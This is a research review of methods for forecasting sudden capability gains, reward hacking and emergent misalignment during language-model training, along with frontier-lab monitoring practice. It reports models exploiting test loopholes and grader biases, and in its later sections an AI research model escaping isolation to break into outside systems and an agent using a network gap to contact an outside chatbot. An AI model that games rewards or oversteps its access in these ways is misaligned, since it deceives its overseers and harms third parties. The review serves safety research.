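Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) observed a long plateau and then a jump in performance across a family of problems in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a small programming language for its solutions, so the model could not have seen any of these solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept a tape only if it contains a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

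Sun and colleagues made no progress when they trained with an all-or-nothing reward, which required a program to pass every test case. They then gave partial credit for the share of test cases passed. This score improved for about 100 steps and stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. They switched back to the all-or-nothing reward from a checkpoint in this warm-up phase. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. In a second task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls, the success rate on the training problems stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to about 70%.

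Sun and colleagues call these jumps grokking, but "abrupt transition" is a better description because the model had not fitted its training problems beforehand. Its reward on them was near zero. The plateau may also have been less flat than it looked. Each step used 768 attempts, so a rise in the success rate from 0.01% to just under 1% would take the model from about one success every 13 steps to seven or eight per step. Plotting the success rate on a logarithmic axis might have shown such a rise well before the jump. Sun and colleagues looked for ways to shorten the plateau but did not try to forecast when it would end.

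Partial credit did rise hundreds of steps before the jump, but it is an unreliable alarm. On a harder Manufactoria family it also rose a little and then stalled, and no program ever passed every test. (The run may have been too short, so this is not a proper blocked run.)

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with different starting success rates. The task was to produce one exact film quotation, and the reward depended on getting all of it right.

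| Model | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The first model spent about 40 steps on a plateau before it learned the quotation. The ordering fits the arithmetic above, and the second model may still have been on its plateau when training ended. But the starting rate alone is not enough to predict the outcome. On a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, another model began at 3.9%, slightly higher than the first model. It reached only 10% with an all-or-nothing reward, but 92% with partial credit for five intermediate steps of the solution.

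Clay and colleagues also trained a copy of that model to avoid the right answer before they began reinforcement learning. With partial credit, its average reward rose steadily to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer. Predicting imminent success from the rising reward would have been a false alarm.

### New skills and revealed skills

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Yue and colleagues, whose work Sun and colleagues discuss, found that the original model matches or beats the trained one when both get many attempts at each problem. On this view, training makes the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

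The Manufactoria result is the best counterexample here, but it is hard to establish by sampling that a model never succeeds. If the model had made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, a true success rate of 1 in 10,000 would still have produced no successes about 28% of the time. The language was certainly new to the model, but it is harder to say how much of the reasoning was new.

The opposite case, a skill that is present but hidden, is easier to demonstrate. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B 500 steps each of reinforcement learning on simple arithmetic word problems. Two checkpoints both scored 3.5% beforehand. With rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%, so there was a large difference between them that the initial test score did not reflect.

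They then replaced the reward with a coin toss, which carries no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement has to come from abilities already in the model or from hints in the prompt. The table gives the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, at three moments in training. Mid-training is a stage after pretraining that uses more selective text.

| Checkpoint | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
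|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens of pretraining | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| After a further 5 billion tokens of mid-training | Large gain | 26.8 |

At the end of pretraining the model answered 2.5% of the problems correctly, but 500 steps of training with correct rewards raised its accuracy above 80% on average. Accuracy can rise even when the training questions are meaningless. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, training with random rewards raised a checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its accuracy never exceeded 23%.

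Results of the random-reward test vary widely. The average gain of 26.8 points came from four successful runs out of eight, and across twelve mid-training checkpoints the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may only be learning a more reliable way of choosing its answers.

The measurements that could warn of a sudden gain depend on whether the skill is hidden or new. If it is hidden, a developer can find it before the main reinforcement learning run starts by giving a checkpoint a short burst of training or a better prompt. If it is new, testing the starting model can show only that the skill is absent, so the developer needs to track signals that grow during the run, such as the success rate on a logarithmic scale. Neither study tested a warning method of this kind.

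### Broad misalignment from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change a model's general behaviour. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security holes, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. In DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, the two copies answered about equally well until step 8, after which the copy trained on insecure code got sharply worse.

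By the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared, the affected models had learned 93% of the narrow task on average. Developers can therefore avoid most of the damage by stopping early. This pattern is a poor warning sign, however, because only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds tested. The timing also varied. Qwen3-235B was still safe at step 24 with one seed but was safe only until step 12 with the other. Schreiber and Goldstein saved about eight checkpoints per run and counted misalignment as present once the difference was statistically significant, so they could have missed a slow early rise.

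Signals inside the network have given little extra warning time. The monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tracks seven directions in the model's internal signals, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Every 10 steps, it measures how far the model has moved along each direction while reading 115 neutral prompts, and converts the result into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. It missed only 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints, but its median warning was zero steps.

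The total distance moved is less informative than the pattern across the seven traits. Two runs of a Llama model had drifted equally far along the main axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The distance also depends on the training method. The main experiments used low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how the weights can change. When all the weights could change freely, the drift reached its maximum by step 10 and no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed.

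*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an internal "toxic persona" feature that sometimes revealed misalignment before the model's sampled answers did. This does not establish a consistent lead time, but it fits other evidence that fine-tuning largely reveals this behaviour rather than creating it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt blocked a persona direction throughout low-rank fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when a random direction was blocked, and the model still learned the narrow coding task. However, in the same experiment, steering a full fine-tuning run away from the persona raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, which complicates the interpretation.

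If the persona already exists in the original model, some of the outcome should be predictable before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use the original model's internal signals as it read each test question to predict how well aligned its answers would be after fine-tuning. Their result does not show when during fine-tuning the change happens.

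### The onset of reward hacking

A model can also learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might write code that returns the expected answers to the visible tests and fails on everything else. Hacks often start out rare, so their probability can be calculated in the same way as that of rare successes. If a model hacks once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one hack is 1.6% in 16 attempts at a problem and 6.2% in 64 attempts.

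*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, using models of 0.6 and 4 billion weights. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploited a loophole. More attempts per problem could bring the onset forward, as expected from the arithmetic. But a model that hacked more at the start could take longer to reach the onset, and repeated runs with the same settings differed.

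Deng and colleagues' forecasting method uses a simulator that tracks, for each problem, the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other answer. It does not model the network's internals. The simulator samples attempts from these probabilities, then raises or lowers the probabilities according to rules fitted to ten runs of the smaller model. These rules include the effect that a hack on one problem has on others. They then used the simulator to predict the outcomes of eight new training set-ups for the larger model.

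| Method | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the same set-up | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |

The simulator could beat real runs because onset varies so much that five runs give a noisy median. Deng and colleagues also used it to choose four orderings of the training problems, which delayed hacking by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings. The forecast comes before training starts, so it gives a longer warning than any internal signal in this area has given. But it requires past runs with the same loophole and a detector that recognises the hack, so it cannot warn of an exploit that nobody has found.

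*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers six cases in which a model learned to exploit a bias in its grader. Because the exploitation can grow gradually, the study dates each onset with 12 pairs of thresholds and reports the range between the earliest and latest dates. Models tended to exploit a bias towards a certain tone or choice of words early in training, and a bias towards self-praise later.

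*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that a model's internal activations can reveal reward hacking before the model has written any suspicious text. This warning comes while the model is generating a single answer, so it can help block that answer but doesn't show how many training steps remain before hacking becomes common.

Some advice on failing runs describes longer warning times. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says warning signs appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly collapses. They include a fall in the randomness of the model's outputs, a shrinking spread of rewards and a sudden move away from the original model. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models can predict training runs from their logged numbers, and found that the models could not reliably identify a failing run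 in advance. Both findings could be true if healthy runs often show the same signs.

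## Forecasts issued in advance and scored

Howe issued and scored forecasts of two transitions in small networks, using 118 runs of language models learning induction and 466 grokking runs. Howe posted the rules and predictions to a public code repository, with time stamps, before the results that would test them, but did not file them with an outside registry. Several predictions failed, and the paper lists them.

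### How an alarm is scored

During a training run, Howe logs the network's behaviour and some internal signals at regular intervals. A forecasting rule uses only the log up to that point and can raise one alarm per run. An alarm raised after the skill appears scores zero, and if the skill appears without any alarm, the run counts as a miss.

Howe looked for false alarms in blocked runs and in runs where the network had settled on a wrong solution. Howe chose thresholds on one group of runs and scored them on another, allowing false alarms in at most 5% of the runs without the skill. Each group had to contain at least five such runs, because an earlier fit with only one had turned out to be meaningless. Even with five, one false alarm is a rate of 20%, so the 5% limit allows none, and a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 13% would pass about half the time.

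### Thirty models that differ only in their seed

For the main experiment, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language in which each token depends on the one before it and stretches of text repeat at varying distances. The distances vary because an early version of the language let a model succeed by always copying from the same number of places back.

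Copy advantage measures how much better a model predicts random text when the text repeats. The skill counted as present once the model's copy advantage reached 2 nats at two measurements in a row. At 2 nats, the model gives the right token about 7.4 times as much probability in the repeated text as it did the first time.

The 30 models reached this level between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The slowest took 1.31 times as long as the fastest, just above the minimum ratio of 1.3 that Howe had set for the experiment to be worth scoring. A law based on batch and context size, like the one Aoyama and colleagues fitted, gives all 30 models the same forecast.

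The alarm goes off when a previous-token head starts to form in the first layer, reaching a previous-token score of 0.10. The models set off the alarm in almost the same order as they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95% interval 0.911 to 0.995). The alarm came a median of 975 steps before copying.

The training-loss threshold with the 50-step median lead had the same correlation, 0.977, but Howe had chosen its level in hindsight to maximize its performance. In one run it triggered 25 steps late. The original plan was to compare the two signals on correlation alone, which would have made them look equally useful. The slight early improvement in copying that precedes the jump did not help predict when the jump would happen (correlation −0.03).

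Split-conformal calibration on 15 of the seeds gave a 90% interval from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, which contained the arrival in all 15 remaining seeds. With only 15 calibration runs, the single largest miss sets the width of a 90% interval.

Without the alarm, someone who had seen the other runs could predict before training that a new model would learn to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm narrows that window from 1,750 steps to 300, but only in about the last sixth of the steps before the model learns to copy.

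Howe also trained 15 blocked models. Ten learned from text without any repetition, and five had only one layer, which makes an ordinary induction head impossible. None of them set off the alarm. This contradicted the recorded prediction that previous-token heads would form even in the repetition-free runs. In this language, a model can predict the next token from the current one alone, so a previous-token head has no use without repetition. Its score never rose above 0.061.

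### Blind tests and a language built to mislead

Howe then froze the whole rule, including the threshold of 0.10 and the forecast interval, and scored it once on new kinds of run. The first blind test used a wider network and sparser repetition. All ten models learned to copy inside the interval, with a median lead of 1,012 steps. The second test used a different artificial language, and all ten models learned to copy, nine of them inside the interval. Each test also included three blocked runs, and the rule raised no alarm on any of the six.

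These tests were fairly easy for the rule, because the previous-token head was useful only where there was repetition to copy. Howe therefore built a language meant to fool the rule, in which the previous token also helps to predict the next one, so the head is useful whether or not the model can learn induction. The simple alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400, as Howe had predicted.

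The revised alarm required both a previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying at the same measurement. Either signal alone could mislead, since the copying signal also gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs. The combined alarm gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten models that could learn induction, it ranked the arrival times perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

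This result is hard to interpret. In the trap language, the previous-token head forms early for separate reasons, so the copying signal probably determines when the combined alarm goes off. But in the original 30 models, the early improvement in copying did not help predict timing. The choice of language also helped the combined rule somewhat. Two earlier trap languages did not work. The models could not learn one of them, so they never formed the head. The other gave them so much else to learn that induction did not develop before training ended.

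### From a fixed number of steps to a ratio

A forecast of "975 steps after the alarm" assumes that every run moves at the same pace. Howe found that halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and skill 2.27 times longer, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times longer. With the smaller learning rate, a gap of 975 steps becomes about 2,200, but the frozen interval closes 1,125 steps after the alarm, more than 1,000 steps before the skill would appear.

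The alarm came at a roughly constant fraction of the training steps needed to reach the skill. Across 80 runs, covering both kinds of language and every change of settings, that fraction averaged 84.3% and ranged from 73.9% to 89.8%. The forecast is therefore the alarm step multiplied by about 1.19, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 to cover the extremes of those runs.

| Alarm at step | Central forecast | Range |
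|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,975 | 2,775–3,400 |
| 5,000 | 5,950 | 5,550–6,800 |
| 15,000 | 17,850 | 16,650–20,400 |

For an alarm at step 5,000, the range is 1,250 steps wide, four times as wide as the fixed interval. The forecast is less precise, but the rule still works when training speeds up or slows down.

The fixed rule had passed two blind tests because neither test changed the pace much. In the original 30 models, a constant gap of 975 steps places the alarm 83% to 87% of the way to the skill, so the two rules gave nearly the same forecasts for those models.

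Howe found the ratio in runs that had already finished, so it had to be tested on new ones. The range was fixed before five new models were trained at a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used. All five learned to copy within the range, between 1.16 and 1.23 times the alarm step. Nobody knows why the alarm comes about five-sixths of the way through the wait. Howe suspects that the skill competes with everything else the model is learning, which would lengthen the wait before and after the alarm in proportion, but has not tested this.

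### How much the small samples allow

The paper reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, counting the combined alarm. The true false-alarm rate could still be near 9%, since at a rate of 8.7%, a set of 33 runs would contain no false alarm one time in twenty. At that rate, monitoring for 100 skills that never appear would produce about nine false alarms on average. The trap language, the hardest case, contributed only ten of the 33 runs, and those ten alone are consistent with a rate of up to 26%.

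The same calculation applies to the intervals. The last column below gives the lowest true coverage at which a result this good would occur at least 5% of the time.

| Test | What had changed | Arrivals inside the interval | Lowest plausible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | Only the seed | 15 of 15 | 82% |
| First blind test | Wider network, sparser repetition | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| Second blind test | New language | 9 of 10 | 61% |
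| Third blind test, using the ratio | New learning rate | 5 of 5 | 55% |

(These are one-sided limits. Truong and colleagues give a two-sided interval for their spectral-entropy signal, which fell before grokking in ten of ten runs, and it runs from 69.2% to 100%.)

The forecasts' observed coverage is at or above the 90% expected of a calibrated interval, and the rule is much better than guessing. But the evidence is more limited than the phrase "zero false alarms" implies. It all concerns induction, the skill whose precursor researchers understand best. The models have two layers and learn artificial languages, and each blind test changed only one or two settings.

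### Which comes first in public models

Howe examined public checkpoints of five Pythia models, with 70 to 410 million weights, to find out whether the precursor also comes first in models trained on real text. At step 512 (1.07 billion tokens), the previous-token score was already 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the induction score was 0.019 and there was almost no copy advantage. At the next checkpoint, step 1,000, the induction score was 0.93 and the copy advantage was 9.7 nats.

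The OLMo models showed the same order, and Howe had recorded the thresholds before testing them.

| Model | Checkpoint with the precursor but not the skill | Previous-token score | Copy advantage | Skill present by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion tokens | 0.37 | 0.02 nats | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo | 8 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.71 nats | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion tokens | 0.22 | −0.14 nats | 21 billion |

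The order is consistent across three model families with different training data and designs, which is good evidence that the previous-token head is a real precursor outside artificial languages. The results show much less about timing. In OLMo-2, the skill could have arrived anywhere within a 20-billion-token stretch. The five Pythia models all jumped between the same two checkpoints, so there were no measurable differences in timing to predict. Howe did not use the extra seeds available for the smaller Pythia models, but they would have revealed little about timing either, because Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000.

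The Pythia results also raise doubt about the five-sixths ratio. The precursor's lead ranged from one checkpoint to eight, and the early checkpoints are spaced at doublings of the step number. A lead of two or more of these checkpoints means the alarm came before the halfway point. The ratio may therefore hold only for two-layer models in artificial languages, and Howe accepts that it could vary with the architecture or the skill.

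One Pythia model, with 70 million weights, later lost much of the skill. Its induction score had dropped from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A correct forecast that a model will gain a skill therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished model will have it.

### Grokking alarms when the recipe changes

Many of the precautions in the language-model work came from failures in the grokking half, whose 466 runs included transformers learning modular arithmetic and simpler networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. Some runs used interventions from Howe's related papers, including *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026). One kind steers the network's internal representations towards a chosen structure, and another keeps the overall size of the weights fixed. Together they shifted the time of generalisation by up to about 100-fold.

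Forecasting worked well as long as the training recipe stayed the same. A rule that combined several signals gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on held-out seeds of the digit task, about 60% of the delay before generalisation. It raised no false alarms in runs stuck on a wrong solution. On new runs trained afterwards, the median lead was 18,000 steps, compared with a target of 5,200.

Howe then fitted the rules on ordinary runs and tested them on the runs with interventions. The median lead of an alarm based on the weight norm fell to zero. In ordinary runs the norm falls as the network approaches generalisation, so it indicates how close generalisation is. But Truong and colleagues showed that a network can generalise while its norm is held well above the usual level. An alarm that waits for the norm to fall gives no warning in that case. The combined rule also failed, because it used the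 norm to avoid false alarms and the interventions had broken the link between the norm and generalisation.

A simpler probe, which measured how far the useful content had formed inside the network, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning. But it raised false alarms, because some runs that never generalise look very similar to runs that will. So the signals that prevented a monitor's false alarms under one training recipe made it miss upcoming generalisation under another.

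The best rule combined the content probe with a range of weight norms in which generalisation is possible. That range came from earlier experiments on the mechanism and was not fitted to the data. Under the changed recipes, the rule kept a median lead of 12,400 steps and missed no runs. Fitted thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic and digits in either direction.

On the arithmetic runs, no rule stayed within the 5% limit on false alarms. Networks stuck on a wrong solution showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before they generalised. A label-free probe also failed. It needs no knowledge of the right answers, which would make it attractive for skills that nobody understands yet. In validation it had a lead of 34,200 steps, the longest in the paper. On fresh runs it gave false alarms in stuck networks, and it turned out to have mostly been detecting whether a run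 had received an intervention. Without the recorded confirmation test, the probe would have looked like the paper's best result.

### Other forecasts with a score

Most other scored forecasts use runs that had already finished, with some kept back for testing. The most accurate on grokking comes from Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*. They estimate the delay between memorising and generalising as

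delay ≈ ln(*V*₀ / *V*\*) / (2κηλ),

where *V*₀ is the squared weight norm when the network finishes memorising, *V*\* is the value at which it generalises, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The factor κ corrects for the optimiser, which shrinks the weights about four times more slowly than simple theory predicts.

The formula's constants, κ = 0.252 and *V*\* = 2,501, were taken from a single setting. For a network with *V*₀ = 11,900, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 steps. On 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays, whose delays varied by up to a factor of 41, the average error was 17.7%. Delays vary by about 20% between runs with identical settings, so there is little room to improve on this without information about the particular seed. The error rose to 23.3% when other network designs and other sizes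 of arithmetic table were included, and to 67% for the smallest table.

The forecast can be made as soon as memorisation ends, which gives an unusually long lead time. But it assumes that the network will generalise, so it can't distinguish a slow run from one that will never generalise. It would also fail under a norm clamp, because it would give no generalisation time for a network whose norm is held above *V*\*.

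Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, counted false alarms. They recorded the probability a transformer assigned to the right answers on 100 training examples, and fitted a linear model to how those probabilities changed over a short window. A poor fit means the network's behaviour is changing less regularly. The alarm goes off when the misfit exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows.

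They tested it on fresh seeds, with five runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

The misfit is higher for a run that grokked than for one that did not in about 93% of pairs. But no threshold in the table catches most of the transitions with few false alarms. On a different group of seeds, the middle rule caught no transitions and raised no false alarms. Some of the false alarms may have been correct but early, because training stopped at 6,000 steps and a few of those networks might have generalised later.

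*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports an early signal of reward hacking. The researchers asked checkpoints of a coding model whether fixed solutions to programming problems were correct, whether the flawed tests would accept them, and how they might exploit those tests. The answers improved in roughly that order before hacking became common, and checkpoints that scored high while hacking was still rare tended to precede heavy hacking. Because the researchers used saved checkpoints, this is evidence of a precursor but not yet a working alarm.

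EleutherAI estimated the chance of hacks too rare to sample directly. The method starts the model's reasoning with a few words that lead towards an exploit, then corrects for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. Early in training, the estimates were at least 100 times too low, but their trend over the first few checkpoints correctly separated the six cases in which hacking emerged from the ten in which it did not. EleutherAI acknowledges that the test was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits. The experiment also used ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

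Forecasts recorded before the training run are much rarer. Deng and colleagues made a limited one by using their simulator to choose four orderings of the training problems before training models on them. Across these and four standard orderings, the simulated and actual onsets of hacking had a rank correlation of 0.79. The forecast covered only which orderings would lead to hacking later, for a loophole the researchers already knew about.

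Forecasts of the loss curve have been more accurate, because the loss is smooth. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* gave language models and curve-fitting programs the first 20% of 682 finished runs and scored their predictions of the rest. A score of 0 means the prediction was no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means it was perfect. On loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.62. On reinforcement learning rewards, which are noisier, the corresponding scores were 0.43 and 0.13.

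*Meta Models* (2026) contains a forecast for a large public training run by Marin, an open project that develops language models. The forecast was recorded on 25 August 2026, about five hours before the next measurement, when the run was less than 4% complete. It drew on four smaller runs and five early measurements of the large one. All 14 later measurements fell within the 90% intervals, with an average error of 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the project's own formula. The 14 measurements come from one smooth curve, so they are much weaker evidence than 14 separate tests, and a sudden gain in one skill might not have shown in the curve. The run crashed at step 58,020, before it was 15% complete, so the forecast of 2.031 for its final loss went untested.

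## Warning signals in frontier training runs

Howe fitted an alarm to finished training runs and tested it on new ones, including 33 in which the skill could not form. A developer usually trains a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, only once, so any warning has to come from that single run, from earlier, smaller runs, or from testing the model as it trains.

### What developers check during a run

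Developers publish little about what happens during their largest training runs, and most of the public detail concerns OpenAI. In July 2026, one of its research models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since tightened its procedures and described them in several documents.

According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company tests for potentially harmful capabilities throughout training and uses the results to plan launches and safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. A sudden gain in the middle of a training run could therefore require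 new safeguards with little warning.

By 7 August 2026, OpenAI had decided that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have critical cybersecurity skills. *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The 25 days between those dates gave some warning, but the first judgement already rested on preliminary evidence of what Astra could do, so it was more an early detection than a prediction.

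OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. OpenAI uses the smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, but does not mention using them to predict when skills will appear.

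The same document describes a monitoring system for reinforcement learning runs in which models use tools. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more compute-intensive automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers.

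In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for the whole period from training to release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) summarises the main rules. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access because it can't yet rely on them to behave well. During training, it also tests how easy a model is to monitor, for instance by checking whether a model that intends to cheat writes this in its reasoning. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

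Even after monitors detect a problem, people can take hours to stop a training run. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A few hours' warning of a dangerous skill would have been enough to halt the run, but not to design new safeguards.

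OpenAI's classifiers are based on a model's internal activity, like many of the signals in the small experiments. But they are designed to detect misbehaviour that is already happening, and a model can acquire a dangerous skill without misbehaving. No frontier developer appears to have published work that uses a precursor, a progress measure or the LLC to forecast a skill in a large run.

### Compute triggers and safety margins

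Some frameworks tie testing to the amount of compute used. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms), including during a run, and at least every three months. It also aimed for a sixfold safety margin so that training could continue during the tests. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these documents, so the figures here serve only as examples of the approach.

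OpenAI's rules depend less on compute. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under the EU's AI Act, uses the law's compute thresholds, but its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lets developers define their own trigger points by time, training compute or stage of development. It also calls for a safety margin when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable.

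Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management in AI is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of it by law.

A margin measured in compute works well for a skill that grows steadily. Suppose a developer tests at one unit of compute, finds nothing, and tests again at four. A skill that appears at 1.1 units will go unnoticed while compute more than triples. A sixfold margin prevents this only if some test turns positive long before the skill becomes dangerous. When a skill appears abruptly, its own score stays near chance until the end, so the developer has to know which easier skill reliably appears earlier and test for that one.

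### How close together the checks must be

Howe's alarm went off about 84% of the way to the skill. If a skill arrives after *T* tokens of training, the precursor is then visible without the skill only between 0.84*T* and *T*. Suppose the developer tests each time the number of tokens has grown by a factor *r*, and the skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale. The chance that a test lands in the warning window is

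ln(1/0.84) / ln *r* = 0.174 / ln *r*.

The last column of the table gives the number of tests needed to cover a hundredfold increase in tokens, for example from 1% of a run to the end.

| Tokens grow between tests by a factor of | Chance of a test inside the window | Tests per hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13%, or one in eight | 3 |
| 2 | 25%, or one in four | 7 |
| 1.5 | 43% | 11 |
| 1.19 | 100% | 26 |

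The developer will usually find either both the precursor and the skill or neither. If they find only the precursor, the skill should arrive within the next 19% of tokens, however far apart the tests are, because the precursor forms only shortly before the skill. The chance of finding only the precursor varies a good deal with the 84% figure. That figure ranged from 74% to 90% in Howe's individual runs, so the chance with doubling intervals ranges from 44% to 16%.

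If the developer tests after every 1% of the run, a skill that arrives halfway through has a window that spans 8% of the run, so about eight tests fall inside it. A skill that arrives 2% of the way through has a window of only 0.32% of the run, so the chance that a test falls inside it is about one in three. The skills that worry frontier developers probably arrive late, so tests at regular intervals should work better than tests at each doubling.

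Widely spaced checks can also make two events look like one. In the Pythia model with a billion weights, induction heads seem to appear together with attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token whatever the text. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* warns that more frequent checks may show two separate transitions, and recommends testing for skills at intermediate checkpoints as well as the last one. Outside researchers can't recover checkpoints that nobody saved, but the developer of a new model can decide before training to save more.

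### Obstacles that better knowledge could reduce

The 84% figure is for one skill, whose precursor researchers already knew. Olsson and colleagues described in 2022 how induction heads form, four years before Howe's scored alarm. Nobody knows of a comparable precursor for breaking into a well-defended network, and a skill that broad may not depend on any single circuit.

Some broad skills may nevertheless be easier to forecast than induction, because they consist of many steps that must all succeed, like the ten-token answers above. If an attack takes 50 steps, raising a model's reliability from 90% to 99% per step raises its rate of complete success from 0.5% to about 61%. A developer who measured single steps could predict that gain without knowing anything about the model's internals. This calculation is only a rough guide, since a capable model can notice and fix its mistakes.

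For skills that do depend on a particular circuit, a developer could look for precursors in small pilot runs, as researchers did with induction. Pilots would also supply the blocked runs that a single frontier run lacks. To show with 95% confidence that an alarm goes off wrongly in fewer than 5% of runs, a developer needs 59 blocked runs without a false alarm. Together, 59 pilots would use about 6% of the main run's compute if each used a thousandth of it, or 59% if each used a hundredth. One set of pilots could serve several skills, provided the training data leaves out everything that would teach any of them.

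Pilot runs are useful only if their results carry over to the larger run, and the evidence on this is mixed. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size did not significantly affect when induction heads formed, but Michaelov and colleagues found that larger Pythia models went through their early phases sooner. A developer could run pilots at several sizes and check for a trend. The Marin project similarly used four smaller runs to forecast loss, although loss changes much more smoothly than skills do.

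Training recipes also change from one frontier model to the next, and several of Howe's grokking alarms failed after such changes. Developers can rerun the pilots with each new recipe and favor rules that adjust to the pace of training, such as Howe's ratio.

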